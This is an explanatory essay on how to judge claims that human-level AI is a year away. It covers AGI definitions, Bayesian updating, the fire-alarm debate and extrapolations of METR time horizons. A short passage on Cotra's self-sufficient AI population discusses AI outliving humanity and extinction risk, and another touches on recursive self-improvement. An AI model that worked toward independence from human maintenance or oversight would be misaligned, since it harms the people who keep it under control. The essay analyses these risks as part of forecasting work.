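# Strong evidence that human-level AI is a year away: what would count, and how labs and governments would react

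## What "human-level AI within a year" means

Human-level AI, which most of the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, from accounting and legal drafting to scientific research. The few companies that train the most capable AI models are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them have made AGI an explicit goal, and some have predicted when it will arrive. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the US government, in which the company expected "powerful AI", with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027.

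Two people can both predict that human-level AI is a year away, look at the same AI system twelve months later, and disagree about whether the prediction came true. Before anyone can weigh evidence for the prediction, the person making it has to specify which capability it concerns, whether the system must be on the market or need only exist inside a lab, and whether the date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

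### Which capability

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey of experts and practised forecasters that uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and able to outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard does not rise if professionals later improve with AI's help. The definition is hard to meet because it covers every such occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and analysts would still not count as AGI if it fell short in one other office job.

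Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, defines human-level AI by lists of tests instead of occupations. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the Metaculus question, reproduces part of the list for "general" AI. A single software system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it from a person. The list also includes a robotics task. A companion question on "weakly general" AI has no robotics task and requires only conversation, language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition with robotics could be both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind, so an AI that did remote office jobs well might fail. But the list doesn't test long projects or original scientific insight,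 so an AI might pass and still be useless for most of those jobs.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its central milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), on the work that labs do themselves. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group's earlier *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a stronger definition, in which a SAR fully automates AI research and makes human researchers obsolete. A lab could meet the first definition but not the second, because it might prefer an all-AI team to an all-human one and still get the best results from a mixed team.

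A SAR differs from a very good programmer in its "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the group's model, a SAR has as much research taste as a lab would have if all its researchers were as good as its best one. An earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, requires only programming ability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places that milestone at the point where a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

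The next milestone after SAR is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what Kokotajlo and colleagues mean by "AGI" in their charts. Under the 2025 model's test, a system placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It only needs to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. TED-AI could therefore exist while most office workers kept their jobs, because there were too few chips to replace them. Compared with the survey definition, TED-AI requires more skill, but it allows failure in one remote job out of twenty and has no price limit.

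Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tries to avoid the term AGI because people keep weakening its definition. In early 2026 she proposed a different milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. This population includes AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them. If every human suddenly died, the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely. To do so, they would have to mine, make chips, repair the grid and, in time, do new science. She chose this milestone partly because it bears on the risk of human extinction from AI, since AIs that still depended on human maintenance crews would also destroy themselves by killing everyone.

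| Milestone | What the system must do | Physical work | Where it must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a short list of conversation, language, maths and game tests | None | Anywhere, once its makers announce it |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Pass a two-hour Turing test and further tests | A robotics task | Anywhere, once its makers announce it |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | None | On the market, at no more than five times the human cost |
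| SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | Replace the best human AI researchers | None | Inside one lab |
| TED-AI (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None | Inside one lab |
| Self-sufficient AI population (Planned Obsolescence) | Maintain and reproduce itself without people | Mines, chip plants, power grid | Across an industrial economy |

The weakly general bar could fall years before the rest, because none of its tasks resemble a job. Among the harder milestones, SAR is the most likely to come early, because it covers only one occupation, and it is the one that the companies building it know best. A lab could plausibly have a SAR a year or more before any product met the survey definition, which adds all the other professions, a price and a commercial release. The step from SAR to TED-AI might be short or long. Some simulations in the *AI Futures Timelines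 and Takeoff Model* go from SAR to superintelligence, far beyond the best humans, within months. In others, the acceleration dies down, and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

Self-sufficiency comes last on almost any view. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the raw capability existed, but even that delay would put self-sufficiency outside a one-year claim. Metaculus's "general" AI is harder to place in the order, because poor robot dexterity could keep AI from meeting that definition long after a SAR had taken over a lab's research.

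### Inside a lab, and with nobody braking

Labs use their new models before they sell them. The AI systems that sped up Anthropic's research in 2026 were unreleased, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the company finished training three of them between July and October. Someone who predicts a SAR could therefore be right for months before there is anything to show the public. A prediction in the survey's sense avoids this problem because the system has to be on sale, but it will also tend to come true later. The survey's question adds a further delay because it concerned when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and reaching that agreement can take time.

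Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and this remaining condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR next year without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule it out. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. A headline could report either number, and a reader who compared this forecaster's 60% with somebody else's 42% would think they disagreed about the technology, when only the 42% accounted for a possible slowdown.

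The condition matters more here than in most forecasting because the forecast can change the outcome. Lifland and colleagues follow their forecast with a call to pause frontier development or at least "pace" it (slow it without stopping it). If labs or governments acted on that call and the SAR did not appear in 2027, that would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Had AGI arrived with Astra?

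In September 2026 OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and the argument over what counts as human-level AI started again. Whether Astra qualified depends on which of the milestones above one uses.

The survey definition requires more than strong test scores. OpenAI was opening Astra to customers, which partly meets the commercial condition, but a launch is not evidence that a model beats the best tenth of professionals in every non-physical occupation. Astra was not a SAR either. OpenAI's own target for an AI researcher was March 2028, as the Indian Express notes, and Lifland and colleagues, writing two months after the launch, still placed the SAR in the future. Cotra's milestone was even further off, since people still ran the power stations and chip plants. Astra's strongest claim is to the weakly general bar, which consists of fixed tests that have little to do with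 holding down a job.

People had disagreed at least twice before about whether an existing model was AGI. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI, and the business scholar Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, strong in some places and weak in others. Later the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra answered that Opus 4.5 could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She attributed this to AI agents still being worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which hurt them on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts at one-off tasks.

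### Whether any threshold matters

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that disputes of this kind stem from the deeper mistake of treating AGI as a milestone. In their view, nothing much happens on the day a system crosses the line, wherever one draws it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the usual comparison behind calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

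Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument rests on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. A capable system must be made into a useful product, then firms must train staff and reorganise work, and laws and norms must adapt. This took decades for electricity and computing, and even in the Industrial Revolution annual growth averaged below 3%. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, or ability to change the world, when discussing danger. They argue that power depends on what people allow the system to do, and that people can keep it under supervision at any level of capability.

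They also doubt that anyone could recognise the threshold in time. They read OpenAI's definition as describing the state of the world rather than a property of the AI. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which society should not do. Laboratory tests avoid that problem, but developers then train their systems to do well on the tests, and the scores stop reflecting how useful the AI is.

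This objection is strong against the survey definition and both Metaculus questions, because hospitals and courts would work much the same way just after a system qualified. It is weaker against SAR. The diffusion argument depends on customers being slow to adopt AI, and a lab that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for outside customers. Cotra makes the related point that the AI industry as a whole is lightly regulated and fond of new tools, and that its leading companies already automate as much of their own research as they can.

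Recursive self-improvement would make SAR a real threshold. In this process, AI systems develop better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, the statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Some writers reserve "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case in which an AI designs its successor without human involvement.

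Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this reply. They expect research to hit bottlenecks because some data come only from slow interaction with the real world, computing power costs money, and researchers herd around popular ideas while better ones go unexplored. But they allow that they could be wrong, that self-improvement might bring "some discontinuity in impact", and that the world needs early-warning systems for it. They still maintain that definitions of AGI fail to capture self-improvement, since either could exist without the other. They are right about the broad definitions, but the objection doesn't apply to SAR, which is defined around automated research.

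The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who is far more alarmed than Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, though he finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, also questions the idea of one great step, but for a different reason. It suggests that progress might keep accelerating past human level and bring a series of transformations. In the extreme case, the growth rate rises with capability, which in theory leads to infinite capability at a finite date. Growth in real systems usually meets friction long before that and levels off in an S-shaped curve. The paper treats the point at which friction would set in for AI research as unknown, and most of the disagreement about SAR is over where that point lies.

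### What forecasters measure

Nobody can run the SAR test in advance, so forecasters extrapolate from things they can measure, such as a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A horizon of two hours at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

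A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one score, so people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

Neither scale has a defined point for human-level AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know what time horizon would correspond even to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. A steep curve can therefore show that something is speeding up without showing how far AI is from human level.

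### November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic. Its central finding, according to the Indian Express, was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Five days later the AI Futures update forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, a view all its contributors shared. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The suddenly respectable prediction was thus fairly narrow. It concerned automated researchers inside a lab that nobody slows down, and outsiders could not see part of the evidence for it.

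## How strong the evidence would have to be

How far METR's report should move anyone depends on how likely human-level AI within a year seemed before the report came out. It also depends on how much more often such reports would appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, one chance in favour for every nineteen against, and the rule becomes a single multiplication:

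odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The base rate is the probability given to the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone with a base rate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, needs a combined ratio of 19 to reach 50%. Reaching 90%, or 9 to 1, takes 9 × 19 = 171. With a base rate of 20%, or 1 to 4, reaching 50% takes a ratio of only 4, and reaching 90% takes 36.

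Signals that sound strong can fall far short of what is needed. Suppose a signal appears in 90% of final years, meaning the twelve months before human-level AI arrives, and in 30% of all other years. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing it raises a 5% probability of being in a final year only to about 14%. Out of 1,000 imaginary years, 50 would be final years, and 45 of those would show the signal. So would 285 of the 950 other years, which means 285 of the 330 sightings would be false alarms.

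The absence of the same signal would be more informative than its presence. The signal is missing from 10% of final years and 70% of ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of one seventh, so its absence would lower a 5% probability to less than 1%. A sign that nearly always comes before human-level AI, but is also fairly common in other years, is much better for ruling the claim out than for establishing it.

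### Where a base rate comes from

Human-level AI has never been built, so there is no record of how often it arrives. One substitute is a historical reference class, a set of similar past cases. The simplest is the years of AI research so far, all of which have ended without success. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next attempt a 1 in n + 2 chance of success after n failures in a row. Researchers usually date their field from 1956, so seventy failed years give a chance of 1 in 72, or 1.4%. But the early decades arguably shouldn't count, because computers were too weak for success to be possible. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images, gives fourteen failures and a chance of 1 in 16, or about 6%.

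Alternatively, one can take a forecaster's full probability distribution over arrival dates and read off the share that falls in the next twelve months. Many published forecasts give only the date by which the chance reaches 50%. One can still calculate a one-year probability from that date by assuming the same chance every year, though few forecasters would accept the assumption. Under it, Kokotajlo's August forecast of an even chance of a SAR before 2029 implies about 25% a year.

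The wording of a question can matter as much as the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), cites a survey of 352 presenters at two machine-learning conferences. Those asked when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years, while those asked about every task gave the same chance within 44 years. Commenters on the essay attributed part of the gap to the questionnaire, in which the first group answered questions about several individual occupations before the question about all of them.

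| Source of the one-year base rate | Base rate | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, every occupation | 0.6% | 174 | 1,567 |
| No success since 1956 | 1.4% | 71 | 639 |
| Survey, every task | 1.6% | 63 | 567 |
| No success since 2012 | 6% | 15 | 135 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 25% | 3 | 27 |

The rows concern different milestones, and a SAR should have a higher base rate than the automation of every occupation. Even so, much of the answer depends on the choice of row. A signal with a ratio of 3 moves someone who starts at 25% to 50% and someone who starts at 1.4% to about 4%, even if they agree completely about what METR found.

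A high base rate also leaves less new evidence to count. Kokotajlo's August figure already reflected the test results and trends he knew about, so anyone who starts from it can't count those again.

A probability estimate based on a low base rate can stay low until just before the event happens. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The player expects to need twenty rolls at the start, and still expects to need twenty more just before the roll that succeeds. A forecaster who gives every year a 5% chance could likewise say "about twenty years" just before human-level AI is built without having reasoned badly.

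### Five experts and one report

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the signals are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, seeing one signal doesn't change the chance of seeing another. Suppose five experts each announce that human-level AI is a year away, and each announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the experts had worked separately from different evidence, the combined ratio would be 3^5, or 243, which would raise a probability of 5% to 93%. If all five had updated on the same report, their announcements would count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the probability would rise only to about 14%.

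Real cases fall in between, so each new announcement should be judged by how much it adds to the earlier ones. Once the report is out and one expert has changed position, a second might be 95% likely to follow if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Four such followers would raise the combined likelihood ratio from 3 to 3.7, and the probability to 16%.

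To the extent that the AI Futures contributors were reacting to METR in their November update, a reader who treats METR and each forecaster as separate evidence is counting the same research inside Anthropic several times. An expert who had seen the inside of a different lab would add more evidence than another careful reader of the same material.

### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about why even good evidence may not get anyone to act. He starts with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke was let into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.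 Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

In his view, a fire alarm works by removing the embarrassment of reacting to a possible fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people find it easier to act on. It creates common knowledge, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so they can leave without looking foolish. He argues that there will be signs of AGI but never an alarm of this kind, and he supports this with five premises.

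Even if human-level AI is decades away, that is no reason to put off thinking about it. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Anyone who proposed doing nothing yet would need a schedule of what to do later and when.

Yudkowsky argues that big inventions often look decades away until just before they arrive, even to the inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but argues that it felt the same to them in both cases. However, he picked inventions that came sooner than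 experts expected, and a fair sample would include those that experts expected soon and are still waiting for.

Nearly everyone judges how close a technology is by what they know themselves, but progress also depends on the people who know most. When Fermi's reactor was already running at the University of Chicago, physicists outside the project could still have thought nuclear energy was fifty years away.

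The fourth premise is that tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes for something a whole field can barely do to become something one graduate student can do in a week, and the most common answer was five years. So a researcher who finds today's work painfully hard learns little about how hard it will soon be. Ernest Rutherford called energy from the atom "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists still had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them.

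Finally, he thinks most confident claims that AGI is near or far aren't based on any model of progress. At one conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then 50% to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

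Yudkowsky argues that any sign short of AGI itself will therefore be open to dispute. The first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky took DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general, but admitted that others could fairly disagree. In Bayesian terms, a milestone has a low likelihood ratio if AI would also have reached it in a world where AGI was far off.

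Accidents may be just as hard to interpret. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, a later attempt to put numbers on possible alarms, gives a 10% chance that self-spreading malicious software sets off an alarm about AI. It gives a 60% chance that such software does major damage without the alarm focusing on AI, perhaps because people blame the humans who made it.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees in *Beyond Fire Alarms* with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but doubts that even fire alarms work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants seated with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. People do move quickly when someone in a warden's vest tells them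 to. Grace concludes that alarms get people out in several ways, including through authority, unbearable noise and waking those who are asleep, and that common knowledge plays a modest part.

She also thinks groups cope better than the experiment suggests. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, a third goes to look, and concern builds or fades as they compare impressions. Whoever leaves first makes it easier for the next person to leave. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way, without one event that settled the matter for everyone. The students who ignored the smoke were right that there was no fire, so the experiment can't show that groups, rather than people on their own, misjudge danger.

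Her practical advice therefore differs from Yudkowsky's. She wants people to follow the evidence as it builds up and correct for their own fear of looking silly, rather than act now merely because no alarm will ever ring. She also wants them to create the missing alarm by choosing measurable benchmarks before the pressure starts and getting people with authority to agree in advance on what to do when AI reaches those benchmarks.

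The events of 2026 don't affect Yudkowsky's premise about Russell's aliens, since no fact about that year could show that waiting without a plan is sensible. His premise about tools looks stronger, because METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI itself. His premise about peak knowledge also looks stronger, because Anthropic had unreleased models and parts of METR's report were redacted. But METR's access weakens that premise a little, since it let an outside organisation look into the leading project before the supposed event.

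The historical premise, that insiders fail to see a breakthrough coming, holds up less well. Wright and Fermi thought success was far away when it was near, whereas Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Anthropic may still be wrong, since insiders can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic, but the pattern no longer fits. The complaint that nobody has a forecasting model is also out of date, because the AI Futures Project publishes one and revises it several times a year.

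Yudkowsky's expectation that people would not agree has held up better than his account of how embarrassment would keep them quiet. By November 2026 a forecaster could predict automated AI researchers within fourteen months without being ridiculed, though Mowshowitz and the AI Futures contributors still put different probabilities on 2027. This is closer to Grace's picture of concern building in steps than to students sitting silently in a smoky room.

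### Indicators chosen in advance

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Am I Stronger Yet?, tried to do what Grace recommends. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, he describes the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he finds credible and lists what the public should see if we are on the fast one. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet.

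On the slow path, AI keeps improving at self-contained problems with right and wrong answers but struggles with everything else. Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal on their own for a long time, mostly disappoint. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world is otherwise much the same. On the fast path, AI generates its own training data, helps run huge numbers of experiments, and learns to handle messy problems that can't be separated from their context. Newman says he has no clear idea how AI might learn to handle such problems, but the scenario depends on it.

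His public indicators include reasoning that carries over to questions without clear answers, agents that work for hours on the open internet and resist trickery, and adoption by ordinary users who don't rearrange their work to suit the AI. He also looks for continued growth in data centre spending and at least one breakthrough a year as large as reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On a fast path, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on "more or less all of them" in 2026.

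An indicator is useful if someone states it beforehand, if it is hard to game, and if it is rare in worlds where the claim is false. Newman's list meets the first condition, which stops people from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was the sign, but its items vary in how well they meet the other two. Spending on data centres would also soar in an investment bubble, so it is weak evidence. Developers can train models to score well on benchmarks, and people can disagree about what counts as a "breakthrough". Ordinary firms' use of AI for long, messy tasks is much harder to fake and would be unusual on the slow path, but it may come late, and Newman accepts that regulation and inertia could hold it back even as AGI approached.

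The list is also hard to use as support for a one-year claim. Newman had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years, even if every indicator turned up on schedule. His signs separate a fast path from a slow one, but they would look much the same one year before AGI as three years before it. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay had raised the same issue when they suggested that researchers name their own fire alarm in advance, and one asked how much warning each alarm would give.

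Newman considered AI's speed-up of AI research the most important indicator, and doubted that anyone outside the labs would see it. METR's investigation made part of it visible. But even on Newman's slow path, AI doubles the pace at which the labs' researchers work, and progress is still slow because each further step is harder. The doubling in METR's investigation is in how fast the models themselves improve, which is stronger evidence because it already accounts for the growing difficulty. The claim that "AI has made research twice as fast" could therefore, on its own, fit either path.

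### Believing it and acting on it

Someone who thinks human-level AI within a year is unlikely may still have good reason to prepare for it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent half of the $100 billion in damage that human-level AI would cause without it. The precaution pays for itself if the probability of human-level AI that year is above 2%, since 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion. At a 5% base rate, before any signal has appeared, the expected saving is $2.5 billion. At 14% it is $7 billion, although there is still an 86% chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive that year.

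A halt to frontier development might prevent the same $50 billion of damage but cost $40 billion, including lost benefits from AI. The threshold is then 80%, and reaching it from a 5% base rate requires a combined ratio of 76. The dollar figures are invented, but the gap between 2% and 80% shows that how strong the evidence must be depends on the response being considered. The same evidence may be strong enough to justify outside audits or emergency plans and much too weak to justify a halt.

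Acting at a low threshold also has drawbacks. At 5% a year, a government that renews the $1 billion precaution annually should expect to pay for it about twenty times before it is needed. That is still worthwhile here, at $20 billion against $50 billion, but the comparison leaves out the credibility an institution can lose by issuing repeated warnings. Waiting for better evidence can also be sensible if the precaution is quick to put in place. If it takes nine months to prepare, a government told that human-level AI is a year away can wait only three months.

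Yudkowsky suggests a way to test whether people hold back because they doubt the date. They imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else believes it too and agrees on the right policy for that situation. If acting then feels much easier, they were hesitating because they feared standing out. Grace's remedy is to write the policy early, when nobody looks frightened for proposing it, and to have someone with authority carry it out. Astronomers do something similar when they issue an asteroid warning once the chance of impact passes a level they set beforehand.

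## Test scores and the length of tasks AI can do

People who argue that human-level AI is near often start with METR's time-horizon chart, which shows AI models completing longer and longer tasks. Whether the chart can support the claim that human-level AI is a year away depends largely on how METR builds it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them doing the tasks in its suite as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each task, METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives very slow ones less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another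 needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

Next, the AI model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and manages the interaction. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

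probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Extending the curve to 99% gives about seven seconds, but that estimate is too far from the data to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

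A model can also be much more likely to succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon than on others of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the first version of METR's suite. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so running it again wouldn't help with many tasks.

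### From minutes to a working day

METR's January 2026 figures put the length of tasks GPT-4 can do at 3.5 minutes. Most of the other values below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
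| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend mainly on which years they include. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR calculated that figure before it corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* describes the recent trend as roughly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Many people now use a round figure of four months.

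The endpoints in the table suggest that the faster rates are about right for recent models. Getting from o1's 40 minutes to 16 hours takes 4.6 doublings. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, about seventeen months after o1's release, so each doubling took 3.7 months or less.

Forecasters have underestimated this growth, though by less than the headlines suggest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls predicting a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. A month after that forecast, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That was surprisingly early, but a year-end horizon of 30 hours would still fall within the forecast's range of 15 to 40 hours.

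### A working month or a working year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 3.4 doublings (log2(167/16)), and going from 16 hours to a working year takes 7.0. The table below converts these doublings into months from May 2026. The 80% rows start from four hours, the 80% horizon Naam gives for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

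| Horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 10 | 13.5 | 24 |
| Working year, 50% success | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| Working month, 80% success | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Working year, 80% success | 26 | 36 | 63 |

A claim in November 2026 that human-level AI was a year away would set a deadline eighteen months after this table's starting point. Only three of the twelve entries meet that deadline, all for tasks that take a working month. The trend therefore supports the claim if human-level AI means completing month-long software projects with a 50% success rate. For year-long projects, even the fastest rate gives a date of 2028 or later.

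A more recent starting point doesn't change this. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's capabilities index. If his estimate is a 50% horizon, models starting from 35 hours in November 2026 would reach tasks of a working month in seven to nine months and tasks of a working year in 17 to 23 months.

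The calculation is very sensitive to the doubling time. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and doubling every seven months would have brought that to a working month in early 2029. With the projection that far out, Second Thoughts could argue in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The same method now projects a horizon of a working month between March and June 2027.

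These estimates assume that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year after 15 months, within the deadline, and becomes infinite after 29 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches a working year after about 28 months.

One sensible argument for expecting the curve to bend upward is that someone who can plan a month-long project, notice mistakes and recover from them may need few other skills to finish a year-long one. If that is also true of AI, the later doublings should be easier. The case for a slowdown rests on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR time horizons* forecasts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of labs' spending on computing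 power and can no longer grow as quickly as it did from a small base.

The data don't yet support an upward bend in the trend. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. However, the comparison leaves out most of the fast growth, which came later.

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

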